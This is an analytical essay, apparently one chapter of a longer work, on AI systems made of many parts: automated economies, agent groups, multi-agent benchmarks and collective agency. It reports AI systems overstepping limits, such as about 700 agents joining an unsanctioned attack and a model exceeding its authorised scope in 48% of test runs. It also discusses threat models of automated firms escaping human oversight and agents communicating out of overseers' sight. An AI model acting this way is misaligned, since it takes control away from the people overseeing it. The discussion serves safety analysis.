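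All this could change if machines replaced the people in firms. Software managers could work faster than human ones, run in thousands of copies and pool their experience, so human brains would no longer limit what a firm can do. But firms would also stop needing people, and that need may be much of the reason firms are useful to people.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how an economy of automated companies might go wrong. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls this economy the production web. His first version goes roughly like this:

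1. Technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff directly, and can even settle some disputes.
2. Firms that don't use the software much fall behind. Their rivals automate more and more management jobs, including some chief executives'.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another. Together with flexible robot factories, they eventually need nothing from firms outside the group.
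4. One of the firms develops an engineering assistant, which improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers get generous payoffs.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they pay one another in digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have helped them work out what is going on.
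6. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms harm consumers. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content.
7. People finally agree that the firms have the wrong objectives, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

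No firm in the story is trying to disempower anybody. Critch loosely describes each firm's objective as maximising production in its own industry, although the firms' real objectives are whatever training has put into large, opaque networks.

Software that can negotiate contracts and calm down angry employees must already be fairly general, so we can't learn from the story whether narrow programs could add up to general ability. But unlike Borg or a stock market, the production web could probably pass a test of breadth, because its firms could together do nearly any kind of work without any one system in charge.

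### The same outcome, whoever acts

Critch wrote several versions of the story that differ in who does what:

| Version | What firms automate first | How the firms escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | They stop using human-run banks |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate too, and countries with looser rules attract the firms |
| 1d | Bargaining | Software organisations trade in a new digital currency and grow too fast for governments to coordinate |

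The endings are the same because competition favours faster production in every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a tendency that persists whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take turns choosing the route. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than diverting that person alone.

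He also gives a military example, in which two rival countries each set up a system to detect attacks, and one system gives a false alarm. If the system can retaliate automatically, the false alarm starts a catastrophic war. Putting a person in charge of the decision makes no difference if that person has orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

Critch thinks a process like this probably has a control loop that keeps it going. Borg has control loops too, and people choose their targets, but nobody sets a target for competition. When one firm refuses to automate, a faster firm takes its customers. Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

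If he is right, fixing or shutting down one firm would achieve little. He recommends both making individual systems safer and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits nobody has worked out what that level is. Such processes can also be good. For example, some organisations that do dangerous work have routines that keep them safe whoever is on duty.

The idea is useful, but it makes a forecast hard to refute, because almost any sequence of events can count as another version of the story. Four versions by the same person also can't show that the ending is robust. For that we would need evidence from real industries on how often competition has removed human control and how often something has prevented that.

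### Institutions that no longer need people

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a similar economy. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company's inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive would like a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The company ultimately exists so that a mother can drive her child to football practice.

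The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business program. Each change increases profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. This economy could grow very fast and eventually reach other planets, but it would no longer serve any purpose.

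In Critch's scenario, people die because the companies use up resources that humans need. Alexander worries more that economic activity could lose its purpose, and he is less sure than Critch that his scenario would happen. He thinks a laboratory would probably produce a superintelligence before anyone could build a whole economy around such companies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI tries to seize power. People influence institutions partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation.

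A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that 60% would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to provide what everyone else needs.

States also depend on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more easily than governments that rely on taxing them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. If AI also ran the police and army, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

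The comparison supports the general idea but not its most extreme form. Oil states still need people for most jobs, so none of them shows how a government would act if it needed nobody. The size of the effect also varies. Norway has a lot of oil but is a healthy democracy, and it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions might survive after a government stops depending on its people, even though that dependence helped create them.

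Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the early signs could be reassuring. In a simplified model they include, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

### Whether good assistants would prevent it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that the story leaves out a step. If each automated chief executive were really trying to help its owners, it would take part in the same trade and produce just as efficiently, but then hand over the proceeds. It would also warn the board of a coming disaster, and work hard to secure food or oxygen if either ran short. So Christiano thought that the firms in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that they don't do what their owners want.

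Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the board keeps its automated chief executive on track through regular meetings. But the meetings are slow and rival firms hold fewer, so the board tells the system to go ahead without asking, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree on it. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want was a central example of misalignment.

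They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano considered owners who reinvest 99% of their income and one who reinvests only 95%. If everyone earns the same rate of return, then by the time the others' wealth has grown by a factor of *G*, hers has grown by

*G*^(0.95/0.99).

By the time the others are 10,000 times richer, she is about 6,900 times richer, so her wealth relative to theirs has fallen by only about a third. (Christiano roughly estimated a half.) At that rate, competition would take an extremely long time to eliminate owners who spend money on people.

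Critch was thinking instead of the time that human supervision takes. If supervision halves a firm's growth rate, the firm will have grown only 100-fold when its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs will have fallen by 99%. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether keeping people in charge takes a few per cent of a firm's income or greatly slows its growth. If the assistants were as trustworthy as Christiano has in mind, owners could skip most of the supervision and lose only the few per cent of income.

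Critch's story therefore requires assistants that are good enough for boards to rely on but not good enough to protect the owners' interests without supervision. That seems quite possible, because a firm can measure this quarter's profits much more easily than it can measure whether a system would look after the firm in an emergency.

Even then, governments could also act. Another participant in the discussion argued that honest AI advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments, among others, that they were about to die. A handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown more easily than thousands of company boards could agree on one. Critch was less optimistic. In 2021, his personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance that cultures would race to give up control, ending in human extinction this century, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system.

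### Who would buy everything

Alexander anticipates an economist's objection that companies need customers. The first companies have to sell to people and later ones can sell to those companies, so every company ultimately exists to satisfy human demand. People also fund the first companies, so they should end up owning the rest, if only indirectly.

Alexander sees two ways this could fail by accident. One is a closed loop. Suppose one company makes mining robots and accepts payment in steel, while another mines steel and accepts payment in robots. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines 12 tonnes before it wears out, the pair can grow by 20% each cycle without selling anything to a person. A real loop would also need energy, land and spare parts, and he doesn't know whether a whole economy could run as such a loop.

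Small automated loops have run away before. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to over $20 million. Suppose one program always charges 30% more than the other, which always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. A price like that does little harm because nobody has to pay it.

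The other way is gradual distortion. If 100 layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer passes on 99% of what the companies below it want, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what the customer wants reaches the mine. This assumes that the errors add up and that nobody further down the chain complains.

The demand objection is a good reason to doubt that an economy would drift into producing for nobody. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares and whose work nobody needs. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, there would still be a few million exceptionally rich people, and an economy could serve them very well while neglecting everyone else.

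Governments could tax the companies and share the money among citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. That is a danger, but not a reason to reject redistribution, since people with neither wages nor benefits would have even less power.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hinder resistance by using their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underestimate resistance. He argues that scenarios like theirs include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out political conflict and organised opposition. People also react to what they expect to happen. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their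 money and it fails. Similarly, fear of an automated economy could change politics long before the economy is automated.

I would put it less strongly than Jedlička does,

 because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, although mostly to explain why it might fail. Tobacco is also a mixed example, since many countries did eventually restrict it. A reader of Critch's post made a related objection, that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers may turn against automated ones. Both objections make a smooth slide into disaster less likely. They also allow more time to respond, but they don't guarantee that the response will work.

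### Shops run by AI agents

The most direct tests of automated companies so far are very small. Around mid-2025, the company Andon Labs put a vending machine run by an AI agent in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run shops and cafés. A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did less well because people there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

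In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's. The shop follows the order of events in Critch's version 1a, where software takes over management while people still do the physical work.

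The early results were poor. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. On 21 April, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that the shop had not yet made a profit. The next day, Pena's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted Axel Backlund, a founder, as saying that Luna was making a profit. SFist's account seems more likely, because *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts the shop's revenue up to that article at only $2,000, and the shop had staff to pay. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

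Backlund said that Luna could buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that making a profit might take something more strategic. Drexler's proposal has a similar gap because it lacks the coordinating service it needs.

A few weeks of trading in one shop is very little evidence, and most new shops lose money at first. The trial also covers only the first stage of Critch's scenario. Luna's staff and customers are people, and Andon Labs can keep the shop open at a loss, so Luna isn't under the competitive pressure that drives the production web. The second stage would begin only if automated firms started taking business from firms with human managers.

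Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. It would also help to know how much of that money goes to other automated firms, because the production web can't become independent of people until its members can buy what they need from one another.

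## Groups of language-model agents working as one system

Luna manages people, but an AI agent can also manage other AI agents. Most systems of this kind use language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so that they can take actions as well as write text. A developer might have one agent plan a piece of software, five agents write parts of it, and another look for bugs.

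Each agent in a group can discuss its work much as a person would, because its model learned from human writing. But the agents also affect one another through messages and shared files, as trading programs do through prices, so the group may do things that no single agent would do.

Suppose three agents advise a company on whether to buy a rival. The company's policy is to buy only if the price is fair and the two firms' products fit together.

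| | Is the price fair? | Do the products fit? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the policy correctly. If the software counts votes on the last question, the company doesn't buy. If it counts votes on the first two questions and then applies the policy, the company buys, although only Agent 1 agrees with that decision. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that a group can hold views that differ from its members' views. Here, the agents may have no information about the counting method that determines the decision.

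### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear in a group of agents. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, the members have complementary skills, and none of them is an AGI alone. Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings.
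3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

No agent in this example could produce the report alone, partly because each has only some of the tools. But one capable model with all the tools might manage every step. The hypothesis is therefore incomplete without a reason why the skills would stay divided.

Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons. One is that developers often tailor an agent's harness to one field, which can make the agent worse at other work. The harness is the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls.

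The other reason is cost. Suppose a leading model costs $2 per request, a small specialized model costs 5 cents, and the small model can handle 90% of requests. Sending only the other 10% to the leading model lowers the average cost to about 25 cents per request. In this example, using both models saves money but adds no ability, because the leading model could have handled every request.

AGI would therefore appear first in a group only if groups fill the gaps in individual models before developers close them. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR found that this length was doubling every few months, so this gap may not last long. Genewein and colleagues add that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, with the same general model receiving different instructions. They think the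 gains from using groups often come from working in parallel.

The orchestrator provides the coordinating service that Drexler's proposal lacked, because a language model can at least attempt to coordinate almost any project. This makes the patchwork more plausible than a set of purely narrow services, but it also puts much of the system's general ability in the orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could arrive gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator. Shared communication standards would help by letting agents find and use one another's skills. In a market, agents could buy those skills without a central orchestrator. The group of agents might also hire people for narrow jobs. If it still set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, Tomašev and colleagues would count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

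There might be no clear moment when such a system arrives. One proposal is to watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

Gharbawi makes a similar case for finance in *The gathering swarm*. He works at the Bank of England, but the essay gives his own views. He compares trading programs coordinating through the order book to ants following each other's scent trails, which a colony can use to find food without anyone directing it.

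Ants are good evidence that simple parts can produce complicated behaviour, but a colony does only a few kinds of task. Gharbawi accepts that existing distributed systems lack the agency and intentions he thinks general intelligence needs. He also expects distributed systems to be robust because they have no single point of failure. The AWS outage is a reason for caution about this, because one deleted plan stopped all three independent Enactors.

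His concerns about regulation are more convincing. Tests of individual agents could miss an ability that only the group has. If the group then caused harm, it might be hard to assign legal responsibility, because that usually depends on finding somebody who intended or ordered the harmful act. Critics also doubt that the agents' goals would stay compatible. Gharbawi replies that human societies handle similar conflicts through norms and institutions, which is true, although these don't always work.

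### From many AGIs to a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe a later step, in which each agent is already an AGI and the group becomes a superintelligence. The group could take either of the two forms they sketch for ASI societies. One is a market, in which prices or auctions would direct the agents' work. The other is a collective of near-identical copies, in which a central planner could collect the copies' information and tell them what to do.

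People find it hard to run a large organization centrally because one manager can talk to only a few others. If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with 10,000 workers needs 1,000 supervisors, 100 managers above them, 10 directors and a chief executive. News from a worker passes through three people before it reaches the top, and each may leave something out. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could communicate with every worker directly. It would still need enough computing power to read 10,000 reports and work out how they relate.

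Copies may also have fewer conflicts of interest than people do, but they share blind spots. Ten thousand copies of KataGo would all have overlooked the same ring of stones. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown how much a group of near-identical language models can gain by working together. A market could include more varied systems, but it would rely on prices, which have drawbacks such as not showing why they changed. Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to suit different situations.

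Either kind of group might also improve itself. Specialisation saves resources, which the group can use to run more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Suppose specialisation cuts the computing each agent needs by 10%. The same computers could then run 111 agents instead of 100, or about 287 if this happened ten times. The savings might well shrink each time, though, and Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this process would be important for AI.

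This route to superintelligence is more plausible than one that starts with narrow programs, because every part can already do general work. For the same reason, it provides little evidence that narrow programs would be enough.

### The claim that intelligence is social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single mind improving itself until it becomes godlike is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing supported institutions that could do more than their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what the accounting system did for the whole economy.

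Human history supports the claim that groups matter, but people had little choice but to rely on groups because they couldn't enlarge their brains. Developers can make a model larger as well as run many copies of it, so they may have less reason to rely on groups.

Evans and colleagues also use evidence from within individual language models. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering, produce something like a debate, with questions and objections from different perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. Nobody trained the models specifically to do this, and encouraging it improved their accuracy on hard problems.

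This suggests that argument helps a system reason, but it doesn't show that the system needs several agents, because each debate took place within one model. If a model can get the benefits of a group by writing both sides of an argument, that is as much a reason to expect superintelligence from a single model as from a group.

### When adding agents helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether groups do better than one agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so a group couldn't win simply by doing more work. They compared one agent working alone with four kinds of group:

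- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the software joins their results together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another some messages.

The changes below are relative to one agent, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

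| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
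| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

On average, the groups did about as well as a single agent. The difference between the first and last rows comes mainly from how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the only necessary step. The messages between them used computing that could have gone into solving the problem.

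This cost grows quickly with the size of the group. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents and a turn is one round of reasoning and response. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent needed about seven. The estimate for ten agents goes well beyond the three or four agents in most of the tests. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven.

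The right group size also depends on what one measures. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building applications, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the groups grew. Because these figures measure only token use, they don't show that eight agents built better applications than four.

Kim and colleagues found that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent working alone succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set when they checked it on two further sets of tasks. It is only a rough guide, because the best group still gained a little on office work, which was above the threshold, and groups gained almost nothing on work with typed commands, which was below it. The statistical evidence that this effect depends on the number of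 agents also weakened under stricter tests.

The threshold isn't a strong objection to a superintelligence made of many agents, because the group would work on problems that a single agent usually fails to solve. The Minecraft result is a more serious objection, because some important work also consists of steps that depend on one another, and adding agents may only make performance on it worse.

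### How errors spread

The study's most striking figure is that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised groups. This doesn't mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often. The figure estimates how much extra computing work came from failures of coordination. A simpler measure divides the group's failure rate by a single agent's failure rate. Across all six sets of tasks, one agent failed 53.4% of the time and independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, so the ratio is

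63.0 ÷ 53.4 ≈ 1.2.

An independent group in this study also couldn't correct mistakes, because the software didn't compare the agents' answers or take a vote. Centralised groups failed about as often as one agent, so an orchestrator's checks helped with errors, but these groups took nearly four times as many turns.

In one test of web research, stronger workers seemed to matter more than a stronger orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weaker orchestrator directing stronger workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every agent used a strong model. This gives some support to the idea that simple software could manage capable parts. But in a wider set of trials, centralised groups that mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups of the strong model alone.

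The study is only a partial test of patchwork AGI. All the agents had the same tools, and none had specialist training, so the groups couldn't gain much from complementary skills. The best models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also since been surpassed. The results are good evidence against the idea that adding agents always helps, but they don't show what a group of specialists could do.

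### Two million agents and very few replies

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group with almost no organisation, the over two million AI agents that can post, comment and vote on the social network MoltBook. Evans and colleagues describe MoltBook as an early glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds.

Li and colleagues say that a group has collective intelligence on a task only if

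the group's result > the best result of any member working alone.

If five agents would score 40, 50, 55, 60 and 80 alone, a group of them that scores 75 beats their average of 57 but fails the test, because the best agent would have scored higher without the others.

This is a sensible test for a single task, but it can fail to measure the benefit of sending different tasks to different agents. Suppose one agent scores 90 on law and 20 on chemistry, while another scores 20 on law and 90 on chemistry. A system that always chose the better agent for each task would average 90, compared with 55 for either agent alone, but it would never beat its best member on either subject. To pass the test, it would need a task that combines the two, such as a dispute over a chemical patent.

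The researchers added their own agents to MoltBook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task:

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% of discussions reached the right answer |
| Simple sums, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Continuing a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

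Li and colleagues couldn't test all two million agents individually, so they used two leading models to represent MoltBook's best members. Working alone, these models answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions. The network failed badly on this measure, mostly because nobody replied, so the test measures participation more than the ability to reason together.

On the 35 exam questions that did receive comments, the discussions got 8.6% right, while the two models got 14.3% and 20.0% right, a gap of only two to four questions. The researchers also removed direct answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one stayed the same.

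The simple sums suggest that agents could combine information from several others when they tried. But they weren't assigned to help and apparently had little reason to. Two million people would probably also ignore an exam question if they were free to. The study shows that a huge number of capable agents doesn't automatically produce a capable group, but it doesn't show that such a group is impossible.

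### One model with two very different scores

A system's ability can also change a great deal without a change in either the model or the number of agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions. As Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains, the AI has to work out each game's rules and goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, published on the same day in September 2026:

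| Harness | What it keeps as the game goes on | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations shortened | 99.9% | $19,000 |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now allows results from either harness. The choice of harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 percentage points above its score with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On games solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

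OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The model solved all six levels of one game, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

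These results show that a score measures the model and its harness together. Comparing one model's score in a generous harness with another's in a strict one can be very misleading. TNW notes that its own launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

The results don't show that the harness can solve the games by itself, since it manages memory and would achieve nothing without the model. Another reading is that the Standard harness holds the model back. Someone who forgot everything overnight except a page of notes would do worse at a long puzzle, but we wouldn't conclude that their memory did the thinking. Each run also used one model, so the comparison isn't evidence that groups outperform individuals.

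Groups may often struggle partly because their members lose information when they communicate. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent could use its whole record of the task, while members of a group had to condense what they had learned into messages. A single model has a similar problem between steps if its harness keeps only notes. Better ways to pass on information might improve groups a lot, even if the models stayed the same. This makes the sudden arrival that Tomašev and colleagues describe more plausible, though games with clear rules are a poor guide to running a company.

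### Control over groups of agents

Laboratories already use groups of agents for serious work. Genewein and colleagues mention agents that run tournaments between scientific hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. Groups of agents can also act together in ways their owners don't want. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack in July. So the silence on MoltBook doesn't show that large groups of agents can't coordinate.

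OpenAI later built a test, based on this incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but the result describes how a single model behaves, and a group may behave differently. The pricing programs, for example, learned to keep prices high with a particular partner and mostly stopped when paired with a new one.

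Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for the whole group as well as for each agent. They would have agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and real financial systems. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that became dangerous. The market could also charge agents for harming others, for example by filling a shared database with repetitive text.

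*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. If nobody designs a separate market, agents will take part in the existing economy. This may be the most likely outcome, because isolating a market makes it safer but stops agents from doing many useful things for their owners, such as placing orders or sending emails.

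Having people approve important actions would help, but they could have too much to review. If 1,000 agents each sent one message a minute, they would produce 1.44 million messages a day. A person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, so it would take 500 people to read them all. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, though they might share the agents' faults if they used the same model.

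Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a group could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record and restrict the messages between agents, whereas a single model's thinking is hard to inspect. This advantage depends on the agents still communicating in a form people can read. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could save time and money by passing their internal activity directly to one another instead of writing messages. This might make groups much more capable, but overseers would lose the written record.

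## What the cases share, and when coupled parts count as one agent

Language-model agents affect one another through messages, trading programs through prices, and the programs in a cloud control plane through records of what should be running. The seven cases also differ in how easily people can stop them and where their goals come from. Drexler's services and the automated companies are hypothetical, so their rows in the table show what their proposers expect.

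| Case | Components | Coupled through | Where the objective is | Control plane | Speed | Breadth | Who can stop it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Parts of one network | Activations and written text | Training and the user's request | None inside the network | Reads books in seconds | Broad but uneven | The company running it | Strange slips, wrong self-reports |
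| Cloud control planes | Schedulers, controllers, machines | Records of desired and actual state | Files and rules that people write | Yes | Seconds | Narrow | The owner | Overload that outlasts its cause |
| Financial markets | Rival firms' trading programs | Prices and order books | Split among the traders | None for the whole market | Under a second | Prices almost anything, does little else | Each exchange, for its own market | Crash when buyers vanish |
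| Pricing programs | One program per seller | Rivals' prices | Each seller's own profit | None | Minutes, at petrol stations | Narrow | Each seller, for its own program | Prices that stay high |
| Drexler's AI services | Many specialised services | Requests and results | Clients' instructions | Coordinating services | Varies by task | Every task | Clients and providers | Drift towards whatever pays |
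| Automated companies | Mostly automated firms | Trade and payments | Each firm's own production | None | Too fast for human-run banks | Nearly all work | Perhaps nobody, in the end | An economy that no longer serves people |
| Groups of language-model agents | Models with tools | Messages and shared files | The user's request and any plan | Sometimes an orchestrator | Slows as messages multiply | Broad | Whoever runs the agents | Lost information, joint rule-breaking |

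A centrally directed system usually has a single owner who can switch it off, but it also has weak points, as in the AWS outage. A market can keep running after losing a firm like Knight Capital, but no participant can switch the market off, and a fall in one price affects every program that responds to that price.

In a control plane, an engineer can open a file to read the programs' goal. Neither pricing program's table contains a joint goal, so researchers had to force a price cut and watch the response. Critch's automated companies would be harder still to audit, because no firm in his story aims to use up the farmland.

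None of the existing systems is both broad and made entirely of narrow parts. Groups of language-model agents are broad, but nearly every agent in them is broad too. Only the two hypothetical cases get their breadth by combining specialists, and even these seem to need a fairly general component, such as Drexler's coordinating service or management software that can negotiate contracts, to divide up unfamiliar work.

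Although the systems differ, most of them fail in a similar way. Their parts work as designed but together produce a bad result, as the two temperature controllers in one room do. An observer may then suspect a single mind with bad intentions. To check that suspicion, we need a way to tell one agent from many parts.

### A test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes such a test. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with a single chooser pursuing one goal, correctly predicts what the group does and what it would do if circumstances changed.

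The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model includes every part and the rule each part follows. In the simple model, one chooser replaces several of those parts. A translation matches the variables in one model to those in the other, and matches changes too, so that a new tax on every citizen might become a change in what a whole country wants. The simple model passes if, for every change that the translation covers,

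translated result of the detailed model = result of the simple model after the translated change.

This also has to hold when nothing changes, but matching ordinary behaviour isn't enough. Suppose a firm buys steel every Monday. It may be trying to produce cheaply, or it may have a standing order that everyone has forgotten. If the price of steel doubles, a firm trying to produce cheaply will look for alternatives, while the standing order will continue.

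The chooser must also be an agent. In the main version of the test, this means that its rule for acting must always be a best response, so that no other available rule would give a higher expected score on its goal. A thermostat fails this test if the goal is a warm room. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the best rule would be to leave the cooler off on cold days, but the thermostat would keep switching it on. Philosophers often require more of an agent, such as awareness of what its partners intend. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave out such requirements and treat the group as a black box.

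### The actor and the critic

Their main example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, uses those predictions to choose an action.

Suppose such a system looks after a plant and can either water it or not. Watering makes the soil wet with probability 0.9, and without watering the probability is 0.2. The reward is 1 if the plant grows and 0 if it doesn't. A fern grows with probability 0.8 in wet soil and 0.1 in dry soil, and for a cactus these numbers are the other way round. For a fern, the expected reward from watering is

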